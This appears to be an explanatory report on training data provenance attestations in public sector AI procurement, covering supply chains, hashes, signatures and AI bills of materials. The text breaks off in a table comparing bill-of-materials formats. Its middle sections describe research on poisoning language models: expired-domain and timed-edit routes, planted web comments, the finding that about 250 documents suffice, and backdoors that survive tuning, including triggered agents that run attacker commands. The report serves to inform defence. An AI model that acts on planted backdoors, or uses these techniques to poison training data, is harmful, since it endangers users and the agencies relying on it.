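# Training data provenance attestations in public sector AI procurement

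## Why public buyers ask where training data came from

A training data provenance attestation is a signed statement of where an AI model's training data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. Such statements matter most to organisations that use models they did not make, as most government agencies do. An agency that wants a chatbot or a tool for searching case files usually buys a product built on a base model, a general model that another firm has trained on a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, and the agency seldom knows what was in it.

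The security worry is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This could be, for instance, a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An agency's acceptance tests will miss a backdoor unless they include the trigger. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain warned against assuming that web-scale datasets are free of malicious content. They urged organisations to consider requiring a formal certification from the data or model provider.

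Buyers have other reasons to ask. MITRE (2024), a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, advised the White House budget office that vendors should disclose how they sourced training data, so that agencies could look for bias and copyright infringement. It also considered this information critical for judging privacy risks. Foreign control is another concern. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a White House memorandum of December 2025 allows agencies to ask about training that took place outside the United States. The discussion below focuses on poisoning, which is the hardest of these concerns to settle from a record of sources. Such a record may well reveal a pirated library or a foreign dataset, but poisoners make planted text look like the text around it.

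### How a developer makes a base model

Few developers publish the details of how they assemble training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its fully open Olmo models, whose parameters, code and training data the public can inspect. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a count of web documents at nearly every step of assembling the data.

| Step | What the developer does | Web documents left |
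|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Takes 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes them, and extracts the text | 252.6 billion |
| Filtering | Drops spam and adult sites, pages that are too short, too long or repetitive, and text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Drops identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Drops copies that differ only slightly, for example in a header | 9.8 billion |
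| Repeated passages | Cuts boilerplate out of the remaining documents | 9.7 billion |
| Selection | Sorts documents by topic and quality and picks a mixture | 3.15 billion |

Extraction strips a saved web page of its code, menus and advertisements, leaving only the main text. The 3.15 billion documents left at the end of processing make up about three quarters of the pretraining text. The rest comes from academic papers, computer code, mathematical pages and an encyclopaedia. Other developers use similar methods. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), lists extraction, rule-based cleaning, removal of duplicates and a final round of filtering by other AI models.

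The next step is pretraining. The training software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and adjusts the model's parameters to improve the prediction slightly. It does this trillions of times. After pretraining, the Olmo team trained the model in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, then on long documents. They then tuned it on example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions. A firm that builds a product on the finished model may tune it again.

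Several details of this process make a document's history harder to record. When the Olmo team found a cluster of near-identical pages, it kept the most recently crawled one, so the surviving copy may come from a different site than the original. It also repeated the best documents up to seven times in the mixture, so a bare list of documents understates the weight of some of them. More than half of the text in the second stage was synthetic, much of it written or rewritten by other models. For one collection, the team had Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, rewrite web pages about mathematics. Qwen3's parameters are public but its training data is not, so anyone tracing that collection back to its origins reaches a model whose own sources are unknown. This matters for security because, as the NSA and its partners point out, bad data can compromise a model and any later model that relies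 on it.

The Olmo team had every reason to be exact, yet it describes the data mixtures it released as reconstructions of what its training runs sampled. A developer that never planned to publish anything may well have kept fewer records.

### From the developer to the agency

The firm that chose the training data is often not the one that signs the agency's contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, lists AI products for other agencies on a page titled *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence"). GSA directs buyers of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to resellers. One reseller, Carahsoft, offered Claude to government bodies for a dollar until August 2026 under its *OneGov Initiative*.

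More firms can stand in between. In June 2026 GSA published a draft contract clause for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. The clause is mainly about protecting the government's own data, but it also sets out four roles in supplying an LLM. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) summarised them, a developer designs, trains and publishes the model; a system operator hosts it and provides access, typically from a cloud; an integrator configures it for a particular use; and a service provider delivers the finished application to users. One company may fill all four roles. GSA has since issued a revised clause ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Its effective date is 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

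Public buyers get less information the further they are from an AI tool's developer. In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies that what they can learn through a third-party distributor will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate, according to passages quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). The office also expected sources closer to the developer to have more information, as the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported.

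The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, made the point more strongly in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that most contractors integrate or use language models made by others, and have neither the technical access nor the bargaining power to make a developer comply with government terms. The association has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but the budget office, which is on the buyer's side, gives the same account of who holds the information. With open-weight models there may be no bargaining at all, since a contractor can download the model without dealing with its publisher. According to Alston & Bird, commenters at GSA's July 2026 listening session complained that without a contract they had no way to pass the government's terms on to the publisher.

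Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that under the draft clause, a contractor could either pass the requirements down by contract (a flow-down) or collect attestations from the other firms in the chain that they had met them. The lawyers observed that the second option relies heavily on the accuracy of what those firms choose to declare.

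The agency that will use the system may not write the contract terms either. When GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its main purchasing schedule in 2025, the attraction was that the terms were already set, so agencies could skip months of negotiation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). If the standard terms omit training data, every agency that relies on them omits it too. American states show a similar pattern. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, classed 77% of provisions as standard boilerplate and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency. It adds that agencies may never ask about access to training data.

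Suppose an agency wants an assistant that helps its staff answer letters from the public. It signs a contract with a supplier, which built the assistant by adding instructions and a search function to a base model. The supplier rents access to that model from a cloud company, which has an agreement with the developer. The developer trained the model on one billion web documents. So three contracts separate the agency from the people who picked the documents, and the agency is a party to only one of them.

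One billion documents is a modest figure, about a third of the number of web documents in the Olmo mixture. If the developer discarded pages at the same rate as the Olmo team, it started with about 80 billion pages. A clerk who opened one of the remaining documents every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to open them all.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and attestation

The agency cannot read the data, so it has to rely on records of the data. A few simple tools make these records harder to falsify.

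A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Developers already use hashes to remove duplicate documents. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset whose developers hashed every document with a standard method called SHA-256 and kept one document for each distinct hash, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The same procedure works for documents on any subject.

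A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, however long the document. The developer in the example could hand over a hash of every training document in a 32-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick. The documents themselves would fill nearly four terabytes if they were as long, on average, as those in the cleaned Olmo web collection. But a hash cannot be turned back into text and can only be used to check a file one already has, so an agency that holds the list without the documents can check very little. The hash also depends on how the text was processed. The CuraWeb and JoyAI developers used different extraction programs, and if two programs strip the same page differently, the resulting texts will have different hashes.

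A digital signature links a file to its signer. The signer uses a secret key to compute a mark from the file, in practice from its hash, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key made the mark and that the file has not changed since. The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations sign the original version of a dataset, that anyone who later revises it sign the revision, and that they use signature methods that can withstand attacks by quantum computers.

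Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how it was changed. For one document in the example, the record might give the web address, the crawl date, the extraction program and the filters it passed. The agencies advise keeping such records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that no single party can alter the history unnoticed. A dataset bill of materials presents this kind of information in a standard form.

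An attestation is a signed statement about a product or how it was made. A company officer may sign one ("we trained this model only on the listed datasets"), or a machine may produce one automatically, such as when a training computer signs a report of the files it loaded. The signature proves who made the statement, but whether the statement is true depends on the signer's knowledge and honesty.

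### Three claims about training data

People who ask for "trusted" or "verified" data may mean any of three things.

- **Authenticity:** the data is what the record says it is. This document really came from that address on that date.
- **Integrity:** the data has not changed since someone recorded it.
- **Harmlessness:** the data contains nothing malicious.

Records can support integrity and authenticity. Checking integrity is mechanical and involves recomputing the hash and comparing it with the recorded one. Authenticity takes more trust, because somebody had to write the entry, and a false entry signed on the first day will still carry a valid signature years later. A record made by the crawler at the moment of collection is stronger evidence than one a developer pieces together after a customer asks.

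Training data can be harmful even when its provenance record is accurate and the file has not changed since it was collected. Suppose an attacker sets up a website about pension rules and plants a passage in one page to create a backdoor in models trained on it. A crawler saves the page, and the developer records the correct address and date, computes the hash and signs the entry. A year later, an auditor recomputes the hash and it matches, but the file still contains the planted passage. The attacker did not need to break into a system or forge a record, because the passage was there before the page was collected. In experiments, researchers have planted backdoors with a few hundred documents, which is less than one in a million in a collection of one billion.

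The filters in the pipeline do little to address this problem. Most of the filters the Olmo team applied to web pages check for spam, odd lengths, stray symbols, repetition and foreign languages, and a fluent page about pensions passes all of these checks. The JoyAI developers also ran a model to detect content their policies prohibit. That may catch crude material, but an innocent-looking sentence paired with an odd trigger phrase need not break any content policy.

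The NSA and its partners distinguish assurance that nobody has tampered with the data from assurance that it is free of malicious content. For the second, they ask the developer or curator to check a dataset "as much as possible" before taking it in. The certification they suggest buyers demand is similarly qualified. It would state that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, so a developer could sign it in good faith even if it had barely checked.

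Provenance records help once someone has discovered poisoned data. If investigators learn that a pension website was set up to poison training data, a developer with good records can pull out every document that came from it, use hashes to find copies of the text elsewhere, and tell its customers which models were trained on those documents. Without those records, the developer would have to search the whole collection again, assuming it had kept it.

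## How poisoned text gets into a base model

An attacker can poison a base model by targeting the web pages its developer will collect, datasets the developer gets from others, the developer's own systems or the finished model. There are six main routes.

| Route | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed page | Alters a page after someone has indexed it for a dataset and before the developer downloads it | Control of the web address, for instance by buying an expired domain |
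| 2. Timed edit | Edits a public page just before a periodic snapshot, which keeps the edit even if moderators soon undo it | A site that anyone can edit and a predictable schedule |
| 3. Openly planted text | Publishes malicious text and leaves it there, so that the crawler collects it exactly as it stands | A website, or a comment box on somebody else's |
| 4. Poisoned tuning set | Plants examples in a third party's dataset that the developer or supplier uses for tuning | A way to contribute to that dataset |
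| 5. Pipeline tampering | Changes the data or the training run inside the developer's own systems | An insider or a break-in |
| 6. Substituted weights | Swaps the finished parameters, also called weights, for an altered copy | Access to a place that stores or publishes the model |

An outsider can attempt any of the first three routes, because they start on the public web. Nearly all the evidence on the six routes comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models, rather than from real attempts.

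### Changed pages and timed edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data, and examined how much damage would follow. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could get poisoned material into the data. They looked at ten image collections whose maintainers, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, publish a list of web addresses and leave users to download the images themselves. Users may do so years later, when some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys an expired domain can serve anything from the old address.

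The team estimated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each collection for less than $60 a year. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. To find out whether anyone still used the old lists, the researchers bought a few expired domains per collection and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only an error message. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 of the LAION-400M images, or 0.00025%, and trained a model on the altered set. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

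Hashes stop this attack if the maintainer publishes one for each file when indexing it. The maintainers of six of the collections added hashes after the researchers contacted them. But websites also resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded most of the usable images.

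Text collections are often less exposed to changed pages, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. In the example purchase, a changed page is a danger only if the developer downloaded its billion documents afresh from someone else's list of web addresses. The agency could find out by asking its supplier.

An attacker can get malicious text into a stored copy of Wikipedia by editing pages just before they are copied. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot twice a month instead of letting developers crawl its live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found that they could use public information to predict when a page would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. From this and records of how long past vandalism had lasted, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious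 edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and reached 25.3% for one of them. The researchers calculated these figures conservatively and assumed a single attempt per article, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often, although bans and editing limits would make this harder. They made no edits themselves.

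A hash of the snapshot doesn't help here because the snapshot already contains the bad edit. Delaying release works better. The researchers calculated that holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying moderators' corrections before release would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). At that share, the example model would have trained on 670,000 Wikipedia articles, and 6.5% of those is about 44,000.

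### How many documents it takes

Whether 44,000 poisoned documents out of a billion is a lot depends on how many it takes to teach a model the attacker's behaviour. Researchers used to express that number as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models were fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. The documents were meant to plant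 a harmless behaviour in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

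The researchers also tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by further training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share. In another test, they tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

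In the example purchase, 250 poisoned documents would be 0.000025% of the one billion in the training set, or one in four million. With a fixed count, the attacker would still need only 250 if the developer tripled the dataset, and would have more places to put them. If poisoning instead required a fixed percentage, say 0.1%, the attacker would need one million documents, or three million after the dataset tripled. So a buyer cannot rely on a large training set to prevent poisoning.

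Percentages in a supplier's assurances also mean little. A developer that had vetted the sources of 99.99% of its billion documents would still have 100,000 from unvetted sources. An auditor who spot-checked a million documents at random would have only about a one-in-five chance of coming across any of the 250 poisoned ones, and would then have to recognise it.

The figure of 250 may not hold for larger training sets or other behaviours, however. At the average length of documents in the Olmo web collection, the example's billion documents would hold roughly a trillion tokens, about four times the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used. That is a fairly short extrapolation compared with the range they covered. Extending the result to other behaviours is harder to justify, because the researchers say they tried only a narrow set and do not know whether more complex behaviour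 needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to smuggle out data.

Theorists are also still working out when a count is the right measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) proposes scaling rules that differ between regimes and cites recent work that models the damage as a function of the poisoned fraction.

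### Getting planted text past the filters

An attacker who publishes 250 documents will get fewer than 250 into the training set, since developers discard most of what they crawl. Graf and colleagues measured this loss for text planted openly in comments on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments with short texts of their own, in saved copies of the pages rather than on live sites, and ran the edited copies through the Olmo 3 team's tools.

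The planted text survived extraction in 72% of cases. Of the pages that still carried it, 5.5% passed the filters for form, language and quality. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, so most rejections had nothing to do with the planted text. Across all the steps, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would end up in the training data with the planted text in them.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have no comments, so by the same figures the attacker would post on only about 6,500. However, some sites have defences against automated posting that do not show up in a saved page, and other developers may filter differently.

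The method matters to a buyer because poisoned text can appear on a reputable site. The provenance record for a comment under a local newspaper's article will correctly name the newspaper. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines mostly judge whole documents and do not separate a publisher's own text from what visitors add. They also found that outsiders cannot poison the data through advertisements on reputable pages, because advertisements load separately and are missing from the text that Common Crawl saves.

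Using another model to rewrite web pages before training, as the Olmo team did for mathematics, only partly protects against poisoning. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed gibberish and similarly unnatural poison, but about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning.

### What survives later tuning

Souly and colleagues tested their main models right after pretraining. But the agency will use a model that its developer has also tuned to answer questions and refuse harmful requests, and this tuning might overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned text.

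Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to study this from pretraining onwards. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of the data, and then tuned the models on clean examples. They planted four behaviours in separate models:

- producing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the user's private prompt after a trigger
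- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- favouring one product or false fact over another, with no trigger at all

Three of the four attacks measurably survived tuning. Ordinary safety tuning overwrote the fourth, which made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack that made the model produce gibberish was the most persistent, and it worked even when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the training data.

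The 0.001% rate fits fairly well with the finding that poisoning takes a roughly constant number of documents. All the models in this experiment trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% was always one million tokens. At the next lower rate, 100,000 tokens, the effect was no longer clear. Souly and colleagues found their threshold between 100 and 250 documents, or about 170,000 to 420,000 tokens. The two teams used different poisoned text and tested at different stages, so the agreement is only rough, but it suggests that a few hundred thousand tokens may be enough to make a model produce gibberish.

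Backdoors that are more useful to an attacker seem to take much more poisoned text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command that would let an attacker take over the user's machine. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned only the pretraining data, and then put each model through three stages of clean tuning.

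With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived all three stages. It worked best with a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests. Given 32 tries at each test prompt, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare trigger that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, the largest model did so on 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

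In the example purchase, 0.1% would be a million documents, which would be hard for an attacker to plant. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses with the rare trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Even a rare success could be serious if thousands of civil servants used the agent every day. Still, the result is a good reason not to claim that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor an attacker might want.

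Experiments conflict on whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tried. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found that larger models lost more of the effect in tuning. The smallest kept about 40% of it and the largest under 15%. The two studies used different planted behaviours, model sizes and tuning methods, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. All the models were far smaller than those governments buy, so neither trend is a safe guide to current commercial systems.

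Poisoned text can teach a model false facts that it repeats without a trigger phrase. In the best-known test of this, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful answers, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the research team works. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful completions as 4.8%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change. A similar attack on the agency's letter-answering assistant could put wrong advice about a few pension rules into otherwise sound replies to anyone who asked about those rules.

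### Tuning sets, the developer's systems and the finished weights

Tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, so a few poisoned examples can matter. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes tuning on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts that contained the trigger. However, in tests on three model sizes with less poisoned data, a later round of clean tuning on pairs of better and worse answers disabled the backdoor.

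Other work on tuning also supports the idea that an attack needs about the same number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack meant to make a tuned model reproduce proprietary examples from its tuning data. One hundred poisoned examples worked about equally well whether the tuning set held 2,500 examples or 10,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model without retraining all of it. In its tests, which used at most 50 poisoned examples, a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

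It is harder to say how easily an attacker could reach a tuning set. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often check this data by hand. Souly and colleagues observe that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who write some of it, but add that few people have studied whether this is practical. In the example, there may be two tuning sets to check, because the supplier may tune the model again with data that the developer has never seen.

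There is less research on pipeline tampering, partly because it is obvious that an insider with access to the training data can alter it. Carlini and colleagues exclude the possibility by assuming that everyone who handles the datasets is honest. The closest evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues tuned backdoors into models and found that clean safety training did not remove them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that many attackers could get that kind of access, but an employee might have it. An insider may also be able to alter the provenance record, which someone who only publishes web pages cannot do.

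An attacker who substitutes a model's weights does not need to touch its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a finished model's weights. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. An attacker can pass the altered model to other users, which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) classifies as a supply chain attack. If the agency's supplier had downloaded such a copy, a complete and accurate record of all one billion training documents would describe a different model from the one installed.

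### Attempts on the open web

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two of the image collections. They found a few domains that had changed hands or lapsed, but nothing malicious. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset by any method. This is only weak reassurance, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden.

Attempts to seed the web with propaganda are better documented. In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material across Europe in several languages. According to later investigations cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), this network, known as Pravda or Portal Kombat, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently mainly to get into the training data of language models rather than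 to reach human readers. The investigators inferred that aim, and the article count does not show how many of the articles developers used or whether they changed any model's answers.

The campaign planted its text openly, and it resembles the experiments on preferences and false facts more than those on backdoors. It published far more poisoned text than the laboratory experiments used. But most published text does not survive crawling and filtering, and the preferences planted in Graf and colleagues' experiment faded considerably after tuning.

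*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media outlets supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of the English pages in each crawl from 2013 to 2020 in FineWeb, a widely used public training dataset. These include both independent public broadcasters and outlets under government control. The controlled outlets' share of this material grew from a little over a third in the crawls of 2014 and early 2015 to about two thirds in 2020. This does not show deliberate poisoning, since news organisations publish for readers and crawlers collect the results. But at 0.3%, the example's billion documents would include three million pages of state media, and a deliberate campaign could be hard to distinguish from them.

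Publishers' choices also affect which text ends up in training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% asked OpenAI not to crawl their sites for training data. The share varied widely by political leaning and factual reliability, so a developer that respects these requests will collect a skewed sample of the news even without an attack.

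Once investigators have named a campaign, a developer can filter its known sites out of the training data, but not sites that no one has yet identified. The TildeOpen developers removed the Pravda network's domains from their data, along with others under European Union sanctions, and believed they were the first to filter state propaganda this way when training a language model.

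## What a dataset bill of materials records

If investigators exposed another network like Pravda, the agency in the example would want to know whether its assistant's base model was trained on those sites. Software buyers have faced a similar question for years. When someone finds a security flaw in widely used code, every organisation has to work out which of its products contain it. To make this easier, governments have promoted the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. A dataset bill of materials extends the idea to training data.

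### Bills of materials for software

*The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published by the US Department of Commerce in 2021, sets out seven basic fields. For each component, an SBOM lists the supplier, the name, the version, any other identifiers, the larger component that includes it, who wrote the entry and when. Most of these fields identify the component so that a program can look it up elsewhere, for instance in a database of known vulnerabilities. Components can have components of their own, so a full SBOM is a tree.

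In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and partners from 13 countries replaced that list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which has 17 fields. The ten new fields include a hash of the component, its licence and a digital signature by the bill's author. An author who leaves a field empty should now state whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it. A buyer may treat the bill as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

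A buyer can partly check a software bill of materials (SBOM), because CISA and its partners note that tools can analyse a finished program and find components the author left out. No such tool can analyse a trained model and list the documents it learned from. AI buyers also have nothing to compare a list of training data with, because vulnerability databases catalogue flaws in code rather than poisoned web pages.

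The 2026 fields apply to AI products because AI is software. But the agencies added no fields specifically for AI, and they let authors leave out files that are not code. The supplier in the example could therefore list every software library in its assistant without mentioning training data. CISA refers readers to separate G7 guidance for AI.

### The G7's ten dataset elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements* in May 2026. The document lists 50 elements for an AI bill of materials in seven clusters: 10 about the bill itself, 9 about the AI system as a whole, 13 about the models in it, 10 about datasets, 2 about infrastructure, 4 about security and 2 about performance. The dataset cluster serves as a dataset bill of materials.

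The elements are voluntary. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI's notice of the publication, presents them as guidelines on what buyers and others can reasonably expect. The working group adds that a bill of materials is not enough alone and that users need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) had already proposed that every dataset come with answers to questions such as why it was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and what it is suitable for. Datasheets are written in prose for people to read. The G7's elements record much of the same information in named fields, so software can in principle compare bills from different suppliers.

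The table shows how a developer might fill in the ten elements, honestly and without much effort, for the example's one billion web documents.

| Element | What the developer could enter | What the agency still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Name | General Web Corpus, third release | Whether other models use the same corpus |
| Description | Private dataset for pretraining | Which documents the developer repeated |
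| Content | General web text in English, stored as JSON | Which sites and subjects it covers |
| Identifier | An address on the developer's own servers | What is stored at that address |
| Hash | One value of 64 characters | Which value to expect |
| Provenance | Collected by the developer through web crawling, then filtered and stripped of duplicates | Which pages, on which dates, with which filters |
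| Statistical properties | One billion documents, about 1,000 tokens long on average | Whether any of them are suspicious |
| Sensitivity | Freely accessible pages, some with personal data or copyrighted text | Which pages those are |
| Dependency relationship | Derived from Common Crawl, with the names of the extraction and filtering programs | Which Common Crawl pages the filters kept |
| Licence | Proprietary; the source pages carry their own terms | What those terms are |

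The working group gives "web crawling" as an example of a collection method, so the provenance entry is consistent with its guidance. The group also suggests recording the organisations that contributed data, the processing and labelling steps, and the methods used to generate any synthetic text. It does not specify how much detail to give on any of these.

If an attacker had got 250 poisoned documents into the corpus without the developer's knowledge, the developer would still fill in nine of the ten elements the same way. The statistics would not noticeably change, because 250 documents are too few to shift an average over a billion documents. The hash would be different, but the agency would have no clean version to compare it with.

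The elements are more useful for smaller datasets that many developers share. The dataset cluster covers a model's whole life cycle, so a full bill for the assistant would have separate entries for the developer's tuning sets and any that the supplier added. If researchers found poisoned examples in a public dataset that the supplier had used for tuning, the agency could tell at once from the recorded name and hash that it had a problem. The same is true of a public web collection if the developer used it unchanged.

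A hash of the finished weights, one of the model elements, would also reveal a substituted copy to anyone who had the weights and knew the correct hash. In the example, however, the supplier only rents access to the model, so it has no weights to hash and would have to rely on the cloud company to make the comparison.

### One hash for a billion documents

The working group describes the dataset hash as a hash over "the dataset file". A web corpus of this size usually consists of thousands of files, so the developer has to decide what to hash and in what order. Repacking the same documents into different files would change the hash. The dataset cluster has no field for the hash algorithm, the version or the date, although the model cluster has all three. A careful developer could put this information in the description, but a program reading the bill would not check there.

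In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) warn that hashing can be difficult for very large datasets and for loose collections of documents. They would accept any equivalent mechanism that identifies one version of a dataset and shows that nobody has tampered with it. At 500 megabytes a second, one machine could hash the example's four terabytes in a little over two hours. Keeping the collection fixed is probably harder than computing the hash, because developers continue to add, filter and delete documents.

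A single hash of the whole corpus commits the developer to one version of it. If the developer removed a website before an audit two years later, the hash would no longer match. But the auditor would need the entire corpus to check the hash, and a mismatch would not show whether the developer had deleted one page at its author's request or replaced half the data. Hashing each document separately avoids both problems, and the developer can combine the separate hashes into a Merkle tree, which still produces a single value for the bill of materials.

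### How SPDX and CycloneDX describe a dataset

The G7's elements specify what to record. Suppliers also need a file format to exchange the information, and CISA and its partners name two in wide use: SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma International has adopted.

SPDX (2024) added a dataset profile in version 3 of its format. The table roughly matches the G7's elements to the fields in version 3.0.1.

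| G7 element | Closest SPDX field | Must the author fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Name | Yes |
| Description | Description, intended use | No |
| Content | Type of data, such as text or images | Yes |
| Identifier | SPDX identifier, download location | Yes |
| Hash | Integrity method | No |
| Provenance | Originator | Yes |
| Provenance | Collection process, preprocessing | No |
| Statistical properties | Size in bytes, known noise | No |
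| Sensitivity | Confidentiality level, personal information | No |
| Dependency relationship | Relationships to other items | No |
| Licence | Declared licence, concluded licence | Yes |

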